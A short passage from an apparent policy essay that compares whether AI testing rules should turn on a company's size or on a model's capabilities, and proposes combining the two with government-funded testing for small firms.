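| --- | --- | --- |
| Large company with a highly capable hacking model | Yes | Yes |
| Large company with a harmless model | No | Yes, unless the law also considers ability |
| Small company with a highly capable hacking model | Yes | No |
| Small company with a harmless model | No | No |

A law could combine the two approaches by requiring tests based on a model's abilities and deciding who pays based on the company's size. The small company in the third row would have to take the test, but the government would cover the cost and offer technical help. The EMA's fee discounts follow a similar principle, though they have not removed the gap between small and large firms' success rates. The company would also need quick access to testers, because a six-month wait could ruin it even if the test were free.
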